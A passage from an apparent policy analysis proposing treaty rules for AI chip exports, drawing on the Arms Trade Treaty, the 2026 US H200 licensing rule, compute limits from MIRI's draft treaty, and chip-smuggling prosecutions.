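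A chip agreement would do better to leave benefits out of the decision to refuse an export. The parties can still consider benefits elsewhere in the treaty, such as when they decide which harms to list and how high to set the thresholds.

### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

One alternative is to lower the threshold as the potential harm, *L*, grows. The treaty would set a limit, *K*, on the expected harm from a single export, and the state would refuse the export if *p*(1−*m*) ≥ *K*/*L*. A 10% ceiling would keep the threshold from rising too high for small harms. The rule resembles the balancing test, except that the parties agree on *K* in advance and the officer doesn't have to estimate the benefit of each sale.

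If *K* is 100 deaths, the threshold for the epidemic is 0.01%. The remaining risk of 0.3% is thirty times that threshold, so the company would need safeguards that removed more than 98% of the original risk. For the persecution, *K*/*L* is 25%, so the 10% ceiling applies, and the state refuses because the risk is 12%. This is the only test so far under which the state refuses the export on both grounds.

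Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the general case for such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Governments already impose strict controls on dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, as in the nuclear industry. It would be inconsistent to ignore a larger danger merely because it is unlikely.

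One objection is that the rule could bar nearly every export. With eight billion lives at stake and *K* at 100, the threshold is a risk of one in 80 million. If the 10% estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over 10,000 large chip exports, each export carries a risk of one in 100,000, which is 800 times the threshold. States would have to refuse all of them, including the drug company's.

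The risk is uneven. A company that runs finished models for customer service adds little to the chance of extinction, while a laboratory that trains the most capable models may add a lot. But the officer still has to estimate each risk, and nobody has the data to tell one in a million from one in 80 million. Nuclear regulators in the United States can use a benchmark of about one serious core accident per 10,000 reactor-years because engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

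A treaty could also disregard any probability below, say, one in 10,000. That would keep speculation out of licensing decisions, but it would also ignore a one in 20,000 chance of extinction, which by the same arithmetic amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. A minimum probability is defensible for an epidemic or a cyberattack, but applying one to extinction would disregard the concern that led to the rule.

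The more workable reply is to replace the probability with something officials can measure, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft agreement. They say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they propose a cautious limit on computation. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of training times, the 50,000 H200s could reach the upper limit in about 14 hours. Such a low limit may stop much harmless work, and they accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI, but an inspector can tell whether a training run exceeds it.

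### Presumptions and the burden of proof

Officials who can't estimate a probability can still decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the threshold for refusal is 10%, and the evidence supports any figure between 2% and 20%. If the rules presume denial, the applicant has to show that the risk is below 10%, and can't, so officials refuse the licence. If the rules presume approval, the government has to show that the risk is above 10%, and can't, so the applicant gets the licence.

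US chip controls have used presumptions of both denial and approval. The October 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced chips to China, and a presumption of approval for many buyers in countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as long as the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some sales to China, including those of the H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which the November rule also uses.

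In case-by-case review, the burden of proof usually falls more heavily on the applicant. Under the January policy, for example, the exporter has to certify that supplying China will not leave American customers short of chips. If the evidence remains inconclusive, officials decide. US regulations generally require them to tell an applicant why they intend to refuse and to allow 20 days for a response. The regulations don't set how much evidence is needed to overcome a presumption.

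A presumption is also easier to change than a formula. The January revision changed the presumption for the H200, although the chip was the same and its Chinese buyers had not become safer. A treaty would have to protect its presumptions from trade deals, as it would its prohibitions.

### Presumed approval among treaty parties

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, still allows the chip trade to continue. According to the accompanying notes, chip sales within the member states would have a presumption of approval.

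The presumption depends on monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility declared to a new international agency, which would check how the operator used it. An exporting state wouldn't need to predict the buyer's conduct because the agency could observe it. The treaty would not allow sales to countries outside it, partly so that access to chips gives governments a reason to join. Companies in those countries could still rent monitored chips inside a member state, although, according to the notes, the parties could ban this too.

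Sales of chip-making equipment would have no presumption of approval. According to the notes, chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A government could join, build up an industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

That reasoning is sound for factories but understates the risk from chips. A state that withdrew with 50,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about two months, long before the chips wore out. Presumed approval would be safer if the exporter could disable or recover the chips when a member left.

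The draft also uses presumptions for AI development. Developers would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. A run would count as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. Unauthorised development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said about its purpose.

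The table compares who has to make the case under each rule.

| Rule | Who has to make the case | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US presumption of denial | The applicant | Refusal |
| US case-by-case review | Mostly the applicant | Officials choose |
| US presumption of approval | The government | Licence |
| Draft treaty: chips sold between parties | Whoever opposes the sale | Licence |
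| Draft treaty: chip-making equipment sold between parties | The draft sets no presumption | The reviewing authority chooses |
| Draft treaty: chips sold to a non-party | Nobody, because the ban is absolute | Refusal |

### A rule for chips

Presumptions offer a way to make the threshold fall as the possible harm rises without asking an officer to calculate one in 80 million. For most sales, the state would have to find a substantial risk before it refused. For the largest customers, the burden would shift:

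> A Party shall refuse a transfer of covered chips if there is a substantial risk, after mitigation, that anyone will use them for a harm listed in the annex. If the transfer would bring the customer's total capacity above the level in the annex, the Party shall presume such a risk until the customer produces the evidence the annex requires.

The parties should say roughly what "substantial" means, even if they avoid a percentage. They could state, for instance, that a risk can be substantial when the harm is unlikely, which would exclude the Swiss reading. Leaving out any reference to benefits would exclude weighing the risk against them.

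The annex would also have to list the evidence that rebuts the presumption, which should be things an outsider can check, such as inspection rights and records of large training runs. If customers instead had to prove that their chips could never contribute to a catastrophe, none could, and presumed denial would become a ban. With such a list, the company with 50,000 H200s would know what it had to provide, and a hospital with 200 would not have to provide it.

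Like the lighter route for small sales, this rule would miss dangerous projects that need few chips. States could lower costs for newer companies by accepting one audit for many applications. If they instead asked for weaker evidence, dishonest buyers could supply it more easily too.

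## Conditions that could make an export acceptable

Article 7(2) of the ATT requires an exporting state to "consider whether there are measures that could be undertaken to mitigate risks" before it decides whether a risk is overriding. The state doesn't have to adopt such measures, and it may refuse a sale that a good measure would have made safe. Article 7(3) refers to "available" measures, which suggests that the state can't rely on a programme that nobody is ready to run.

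The treaty's two examples are confidence-building measures and programmes that the exporting and importing states develop together. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation adds suggestions from the UN's disarmament office. An importing state could be more open about its military, declare what the weapons are for, or disclose its human rights record. The two governments could also run a joint programme to improve how the importer follows humanitarian law or keeps track of its weapons. These measures all assume that governments control the goods. A chip treaty would also have to involve the company that runs the data centre, because that company usually decides who can use the chips.

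### What exporting states do

Exporting states rarely use measures that address how a buyer behaves. Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, examined 58 governments' public reports and the laws and policies of 20 states for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. States usually relied on an end-use certificate, which mainly helps keep weapons from reaching anyone but the buyer. A few added a promise by the buyer not to use the weapons for certain violations of human rights or humanitarian law. States seldom paid for legal training or for reform of the buyer's security forces, because they had limited resources.

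Such measures are also slow. During the treaty negotiations, participants pointed out that training courses rarely have a visible effect until long after the state issues the licence, and that some never have a lasting effect. Suppose a police force that beats detainees orders 5,000 rifles, and the exporter offers the force's officers a two-year course in human rights law. If the rifles arrive three months into the course, the force will have them for 21 months before the course ends.

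Governments don't agree on what counts as mitigation. Some delegations told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that they mitigate risk by studying applications thoroughly and consulting their embassies. These steps help the officer understand the risk but don't reduce it. Others count the importing state's existing laws and courts, which the officer should already have considered when assessing the risk. Counting them again would make the sale look safer than it is. Officials interviewed by the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre, were sceptical of mitigation in general and saw the importer's own reforms more as background information than as mitigation.

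### The Red Cross test

The ICRC advises states to be cautious about what mitigation measures can achieve. In guidance that the working group quotes, it accepts them if they are "timely, robust and reliable" and if both the exporter and the importer can carry them out and do so in good faith. States should compare a buyer's assurances with its policies and conduct, and an assurance never replaces the assessment.

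For chips, a measure could count as timely if it takes effect before the customer can do harm, robust if it still works when the customer tries to evade it, and reliable if the exporter can find out whether the customer is complying.

### Why chips may suit this duty better

Large clusters are hard to move or hide. Fifty thousand H200s need a building that can supply about 62 megawatts before cooling. An exporter can attach conditions to that building and its power supply, which it can't do with rifles that soldiers carry home. A few servers are easier to move or hide, since a single eight-chip machine weighs about 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet.

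Data centre operators can also screen users. A cloud company already takes payment details, assigns accounts and measures usage, so it can refuse a customer or cut one off within minutes. Armies have no equivalent outsider controlling soldiers' access to weapons. Screening can start on the day the chips arrive, avoiding the delay that makes training courses less effective.

Like fighter aircraft, which depend on foreign spare parts, AI chips need continuing support, including software updates and replacements for failed parts. An exporter could gain some leverage by threatening to withhold this support, but an operator may be able to get chips repaired elsewhere and can keep using old software for a long time. In 2025, reporters found that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from China.

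These advantages mostly disappear if the operator is itself the likely wrongdoer.

### The American conditions for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the most detailed conditions for chips in its rule of 15 January 2026 on sales to China and Macau. An exporter must certify that it meets them to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The bandwidth limit partly makes up for what TPP doesn't measure. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the limits to include them. According to the manufacturers, the H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

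An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks the chips against the application. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes a BIS press release saying the testing would verify "performance and security", but the specifications named in the regulation all measure performance.

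To meet the supply conditions, the exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale, measured by total TPP. If American customers had received a million H200s, the exporter could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

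The remaining conditions deal with the buyer:

- The chips must not be for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have remote access either.
- The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers and pass it to BIS.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them.
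- If the buyer rents out computing, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

### Which conditions reduce misuse

The supply conditions protect American customers but don't restrict what a Chinese buyer does with its chips. The 50% cap helps the United States stay ahead in the total number of chips of each model, but one buyer could still take all 500,000. The cap also rises with American sales, but more chips in the United States don't make a buyer's cluster any safer if it is large enough to train a dangerous model.

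The performance limits also mainly protect an advantage. A buyer can replace one B200 with two or three H200s and pay for the extra electricity. The added expense somewhat restrains large training runs, but a rich company can afford it.

The requirement to test the chips in the United States also raises revenue. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement routed the chips through the country so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The tariff does not make buyers less likely to misuse the chips.

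The table applies the Red Cross test to each condition.

| Condition | Main purpose | Timely | Robust | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | American lead | Yes | Partly, since buyers can add chips | Yes, because a laboratory checks |
| Testing in the United States | Enforcing those limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American supply and factory capacity | American customers | Irrelevant to misuse | Irrelevant to misuse | Irrelevant to misuse |
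| 50% cap | American lead | Yes, for the national total | No limit on any one buyer | Yes, from sales records |
| No military or weapons use | Preventing misuse | Yes | Weak against front companies | Weak, because it rests on the buyer's word |
| Customer screening | Preventing misuse | Yes, if it starts before delivery | Depends on the operator | Uncertain without an audit |
| List of remote users | Preventing misuse | For the first customers only | Weak against hidden owners | Uncertain |
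| Limits on transferring weights | Preventing misuse | Yes | Weak, because copying is easy | Weak |
| Site security | Preventing theft | Yes | Depends on the site | Uncertain without a visit |

The conditions that most clearly pass the test do the least to prevent misuse. An engineer in California can measure a chip's speed, but BIS has to learn about customers in Shenzhen mostly from the company that serves them. Under the rule, BIS will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require an outside audit of the buyer's screening.

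Chinese law may make it harder to verify a cloud company's screening. Since 2021, companies in China have needed official approval before giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies. A Chinese cloud company could describe its screening in general terms but be unable to hand over the records that would show whether it works.

The list of remote users would also go out of date as customers changed. It leaves out anyone with no link to the eight listed places, so a fraud ring in Cambodia wouldn't appear on it. A treaty should require the operator to report large new customers, wherever they are, before they start using the chips.

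Read literally, the limit on transferring weights would stop someone who rents these chips from publishing a trained model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. That would be a serious restriction if BIS enforced it, but a developer could claim to have trained the model on other chips, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for chips bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, while the same company can get case-by-case review for a site in China. American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in China, so if the aim were only to reduce misuse, the presumptions should be the other way round.

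### What BIS has licensed and what Nvidia has shipped

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026, a period that began before the rule. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send, about 26%. The records don't make clear how many of those chips reached China.

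AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports approvals for four large buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If Tencent put 150,000 H200s into one cluster and ran them at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days.

Deliveries have been much smaller. By May the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. China's own government caused much of the delay. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs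 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was also deciding case by case which chips to let in.

Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters report, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), puts Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

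The deliveries are too recent and too few to show whether the conditions on buyers work. Beijing's import policy and Nvidia's decision have probably limited the number of chips in China more than any condition in the rule has.

### Approved data centres

An exporting state could instead approve a data centre once, on strict security terms, and then let chips go there without licensing each order. BIS created such a programme in 2024 for data centres outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators must disclose their customers and security arrangements, report regularly and accept visits from American officials.

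This fits the Red Cross test better than the January rule does. The exporter can examine the site before any chips arrive, and the operator has a continuing reason to comply because it could lose its approval. A treaty could set common standards so that an operator in Kenya didn't have to meet American, South Korean and Japanese requirements separately. The conditions could turn the earlier checks on an operator into continuing duties: verifying large customers before they start work, reporting big training runs and suspending customers who cause a listed harm. The operator would also have to protect customers' models from theft and keep the chips at the approved site, subject to inspections or location checks.

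Export conditions should cover theft separately, because a thief can misuse a model that an honest customer trained for a harmless purpose. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, is about a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the operator time to notice.

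A connection this slow would work for a site that only trains models but not for one that serves millions of people, so a treaty would need different limits for each use.

The facts that justified an approval can also change. The operator may be sold, or a new government may order it to open its systems to the security services. The approval should therefore expire after a year or two, and end immediately if control of the operator changes.

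### Delivery in stages

Staged delivery lets the officer see how the buyer behaves before releasing the full order. The state approves the whole order in principle but releases it in batches, and each later batch depends on how the buyer has used the earlier ones.

Suppose a company orders 50,000 H200s and the state approves the export of only 5,000 at first. If inspectors find that the company has broken the conditions, it will have a tenth of the computing power it wanted. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it about 585 days instead of 58, and the state could use that time to respond.

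A buyer can defeat staged deliveries by complying until the last batch arrives. The exporter then has to rely on the buyer's wish for newer chips, which is strong as long as Nvidia keeps releasing faster ones. But the threat to withhold future deliveries works only if the buyer has no other source of chips. China's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that its government would accept having fewer American chips while its own industry grows, so the threat may have little effect there. It would be more effective in a country with no chip industry, if the other exporting states also stopped supplying the buyer.

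Staging also costs honest buyers money. With six months between four batches, the last would arrive a year and a half after the first, when the chips were no longer new. Shorter gaps would help, but inspectors need enough time to see the cluster in normal use. The treaty should also tie each release to conditions written into the licence, because an exporting state could otherwise hold back chips to win an unrelated trade dispute:

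> A Party that relies on a measure the customer has not yet carried out shall authorise delivery in stages. It shall release each later stage if, and only if, the customer has met the conditions in the authorisation.

### Conditions as an excuse for approval

Conditions can make it easier for a government to approve a sale it should refuse, because a minister can cite the number of conditions as proof that the government was careful.

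The H200 sales give this objection some support. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them, and BIS published the conditions only in January, so the conditions didn't persuade the government that the sales were safe enough. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The tariff also gave the government a financial interest in each sale.

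Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that the approvals cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He noted that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. That is worrying but doesn't prove that BIS broke its own rule. Inquisitr reports that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, and the January rule uses a separate definition of a military user. The Commerce Department replied that the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

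Defenders of conditions can also point out that BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested, although some other applications may still have been pending. A government that could only ban exports or allow them without conditions would have to refuse many harmless buyers or give up any say over how buyers use the chips. A hospital group whose only weakness is poor customer records should be able to fix the records and get its chips.

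The better answer to the objection is to control how officials count conditions. Suppose an officer puts the risk of a listed harm at 30%, and the state refuses sales at 10%. The officer adds four conditions and assumes that each removes 30% of the remaining risk. That brings the risk down to about 7%, so the sale goes ahead. But if all four conditions depend on the same operator telling the truth, one lie defeats them all. Together they may then reduce the risk little more than one would alone, which leaves it at about 21%.

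A chip treaty could keep Article 7(2) and add rules against this:

> A Party shall record the risk before and after mitigation. It shall count a measure as mitigation only if the measure reduces the risk of a listed harm, will be in effect before the customer can use the chips, and can be checked by someone independent of the customer. It shall not treat measures that depend on the same person's good faith as separate safeguards.

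Under this clause, BIS could keep its supply rules and its tariff as national policy but couldn't use them to justify a sale. Customer screening could help justify a sale once an outsider could audit it. A security ministry that wanted chips to track a minority could offer only measures that depended on the ministry itself, so the exporting state would have to refuse.

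## Preventing diversion before and during delivery

Export conditions are of little use if someone diverts the goods. Article 11 of the ATT deals with that risk.

### What Article 11 requires of each state

Article 11(1) requires every party involved in a transfer to "take measures to prevent" diversion, including the state where cargo changes ships and the state that regulates the broker. The article doesn't qualify this duty with a phrase such as "where appropriate", but it also doesn't name any particular measure. In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Wood and Holtom (2020) distinguish systemic measures, such as laws and licensing offices, from practical measures applied to a particular shipment. Because Article 11(1) doesn't specify which kind is required, a port state with a good customs law could claim to comply even if it never inspected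 any cargo.

Article 11(2) requires more of the exporting state, which "shall seek to prevent" diversion by assessing the risk and considering mitigation. The more useful measures are examining the companies in the deal, asking for certificates and refusing the licence, but these are optional because the treaty introduces them with "Other prevention measures may include, where appropriate". Many states go further in practice. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion* (2018), a voluntary list, suggests refusing an export if the state detects "a significant risk of diversion". *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Wood, 2020), an earlier brief in the UNIDIR series, reports that diversion is one of the most common reasons for refusing a licence.

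Under Article 11(3), importing, transit, trans-shipment and exporting states "shall cooperate and exchange information", but only "pursuant to their national laws, where appropriate and feasible". A state with strict commercial secrecy laws could withhold the name of a buyer's owner from the exporting state without breaching the treaty. Article 11(3) also leaves out the state that regulates the broker, although the broker may be the only person who knows both the seller and the buyer.

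Article 11 excludes ammunition and parts, so it would not cover a shipment described in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, UNIDIR's study of end-use controls (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025). A European state licensed an export of small-calibre ammunition based on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out. Investigators later found the ammunition with an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan.

A chip treaty with the same gap would be easy to evade because a smuggler can take the processors out of a server and ship them separately. The American rule of November 2026 avoids this gap by covering chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology, as Morrison Foerster explains.

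### What counts as diversion

The ATT doesn't define diversion. *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, by the Canadian peace research group Ploughshares, finds that states have struggled to agree on which conduct counts. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, defines diversion as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use, during the transfer or afterwards. A 2011 American definition, which Wood quotes, is narrower because it requires the goods to go to an unauthorised end user "for an unauthorized end-use".

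The two definitions differ on misuse by the authorised user. In the earlier example, an interior ministry kept its armoured vehicles but used them in a province where police had shot demonstrators. If the licence had limited the vehicles to border posts, this would be diversion under Marsh's definition, because the use was unauthorised, but not under the American one, because the vehicles never reached another user.

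The preamble to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) supports the broad view because it refers to diversion "for unauthorized end use and end users", which suggests that a wrong use alone counts as diversion. A preamble creates no duties of its own, but it is part of the context in which states must interpret the rest of a treaty. Supporters of the narrow view can cite the examples in Article 11, such as diverted shipments, trafficking routes and illicit brokers, which all involve goods on the move. They can also argue that Articles 6 and 7 already deal with misuse.

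The narrow view may do little harm for weapons, since the exporter has to consider misuse anyway. It would work badly for chips, because a certificate normally names the cloud company as the end user, and that company can keep every chip while a customer it should have refused does all the computing.

Authorisation is also an unreliable test by itself. Domit and colleagues note that senior officials sometimes sign genuine certificates for weapons that they intend to pass to an embargoed group. If the exporting state accepts the certificate, both governments have authorised the deal. Wood therefore argues that states should not define diversion by authorisation alone but should also consider their other legal obligations. A change of destination is not always wrong, because governments may reroute a shipment themselves, for example after learning that the buyer is a criminal.

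### Moving, selling and renting chips

An arms transfer, as Wood describes it, involves both physical movement and a change of ownership or control, though the two may happen at different times. Chips can reach a barred user without either. Suppose a Malaysian company receives a licence to import 1,000 H200s for its own data centre. It could then break the terms in any of these ways:

- It flies 500 of the chips to Shenzhen.
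- It leaves the chips in their racks but sells them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.
- It keeps the chips and rents all of them to that subsidiary.

| Event | Relevant words in the ATT | Relevant American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips moved to a barred place | "Diversion" on any reading, and "export" from Malaysia | Licence for re-export to China |
| Chips sold to a barred owner | "Unauthorized... end users", but no new "transfer", because the sale is domestic | Licence for a "transfer (in-country)", with a headquarters test |
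| Chips used by a barred customer | "Unauthorized end use" at most | The November rule, if the computing exceeds its threshold |

The American headquarters test for buyers dates from November 2023. Some exporters doubted whether it still applied after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026. The test applies wherever the buyer operates, according to a law firm's note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

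Control can also change without anyone selling a chip, if the Chinese company buys the Malaysian company itself. None of the activities in the ATT's definition of "transfer" covers such a purchase. A definition for chips should include it:

> "Diversion" means any of the following acts, during delivery or afterwards, unless an authorisation under this treaty permits it:
>
> (a) moving covered chips, in whatever equipment, away from the authorised route or site;
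>
> (b) giving another person ownership, possession or control of covered chips, whether by sale, gift, loan or lease, or by selling the company that holds them; or
>
> (c) providing computing capacity on covered chips, above the level in the annex, to a person the authorisation excludes, or using the chips for a purpose it excludes.
>
> An authorisation obtained by deceit or corruption does not permit any of these acts.

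Item (c) settles the dispute over misuse by making the licence terms determine whether it counts as diversion. If a ministry imports chips to forecast traffic and then uses them to track a minority, it has diverted them if the licence excluded that use. A vague licence is therefore dangerous, because one for "government purposes" would permit the tracking, and the exporting state could object only under the treaty's other rules.

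The definition would also cover some sales to innocent buyers. If a reseller lied to get its licence and then sold chips to a hospital in Bangkok, the chips would count as diverted although the hospital had done nothing wrong. That is acceptable if the definition only identifies the event and the treaty decides separately who is to blame. For routine moves, such as sending failed chips away for repair, licences should instead give permission in advance.

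### Checking the companies in the deal

The working group's process begins before the state grants a licence, when officers establish the "legitimacy and credibility" of the exporter, brokers, shipping agents, freight forwarders and stated end user. They compare the application with information from diplomats, customs officers, intelligence services and UN experts, and search databases of people whom authorities have sanctioned or linked to trafficking.

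A chip can pass through more hands than a rifle does. Nvidia sells processors to server makers, which build them into servers and often sell these through distributors. A data centre operator buys the servers and rents them to customers, some of whom rent them out again. These companies may be in five different countries, and each mainly knows its own supplier and customer.

The server maker may itself be involved in diversion. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. The scheme began around October 2023. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty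 to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that a new indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the same case. Prosecutors now allege that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but the charges against the others remain unproven. Liaw denies them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

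If the $2.5 billion had all been spent on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would have bought about 67,000 chips, or roughly a twentieth of the restricted computing power that SemiAnalysis estimates has reached China. Running them all would take about 83 megawatts before cooling. A licensing officer normally learns about the buyer from papers collected by the seller's staff, and those papers are unreliable if the staff are part of the scheme. The officer should look for facts that neither the buyer nor the seller controls, such as the local electricity supplier's record of the buyer's connection.

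Some resellers are inside the exporting country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. These deals may have been legal. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so a licensing officer has no reason to examine the buyer until the chips leave the country. By then the buyer is the exporter, and the officer has to rely on it. A treaty could close this gap by requiring chip sellers to report large domestic sales to foreign-owned companies.

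The working group also asks officers to consider whether new weapons would make the buyer more likely to lose its old ones. This matters more for chips, because data centres replace them often and used ones remain valuable. A company that buys B300s to replace 10,000 H200s then has 10,000 H200s to sell. For small arms, the working group suggests making the sale conditional on the buyer destroying its old stock. Destroying working chips would be wasteful, and it would be enough to require the buyer to sell them only to someone an exporting state has approved.

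The list of parties stops at the end user. For a cloud company, the officer should also ask who the largest customers will be, who owns them and who will pay their bills. A shell company can rent computing as easily as it can buy servers, and renting requires no warehouse or freight agent that might attract attention. The cloud company would have to repeat this check as its customers changed.

### How people misuse end-use certificates

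The working group treats some elements of an end-use certificate as essential, including the names and addresses of the exporter and end user, a description of the goods, their quantity or value, the declared use, and a promise not to re-export the goods without permission. It lists a unique reference number and details of intermediaries as optional, though both help officials detect fraud.

Officials have to authenticate each certificate, which means checking whether it is genuine, for example by contacting the authority that supposedly issued it. They also have to verify whether its contents are true.

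Domit and colleagues examine 75 end-use documents that Conflict Armament Research collected while tracing diverted weapons. The documents came from fifteen countries and were issued over a span of twenty years. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and only 14 gave its full details. Nearly half of the certificates lacked a unique number. One authority issued two documents with the same number five years apart, probably because of poor record-keeping rather than fraud. The figures show that officials accepted a lot of bad paperwork, but they can't show how much better the paperwork is in honest sales, because every document in the sample relates to diverted arms.

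Better certificate forms would not have stopped a careful forger. In July 2006, UN investigators obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets that appeared to come from Burkina Faso. It had the same date and reference number as a genuine certificate, and both appeared to have the security minister's signature. The broker it named had links to a Hungarian company with no arms-brokering licence and to a Seychelles company that was no longer on the corporate register. The broker's supposed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. Burkina Faso's government confirmed that the certificate was false, but investigators never identified the real buyer.

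A genuine certificate can also fail to prevent diversion. In December 2015 Bulgaria exported an anti-tank weapon to the United States under a certificate naming it as the end user. Less than ten weeks later, investigators found the weapon's missile tube in Ramadi, Iraq. They concluded that the United States and Saudi Arabia had passed imported weapons to Syrian opposition forces without the original exporters' permission, and that Islamic State had then obtained some of those weapons.

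The wording of a promise not to re-export weapons also matters. In 2003, Switzerland sold more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern government, which signed a promise not to re-export them. The buyer gave some of them to another Middle Eastern government, which lost them, and at least one reached Syria. The promise had not made clear whether a gift counted as re-export, so Switzerland changed its wording in 2012 to rule out gifts. The weapons in the UNIDIR sample were diverted even though nearly all the documents contained some promise of this kind, in 19 different versions.

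Most chip buyers are private companies, and they would sign their own end-use statements. Governments are supposed to certify such statements for arms, but some don't. A chip treaty should require certification and replace the paper with an entry in a shared register:

> The importing Party shall enter each end-use certificate in the register under a number valid for one sale. The entry shall list the chips' serial numbers, the address where the customer will install them, and the customer's owners. The customer shall undertake not to sell, give, lend or lease the chips without permission, and not to rent out computing capacity on them except as the authorisation allows.

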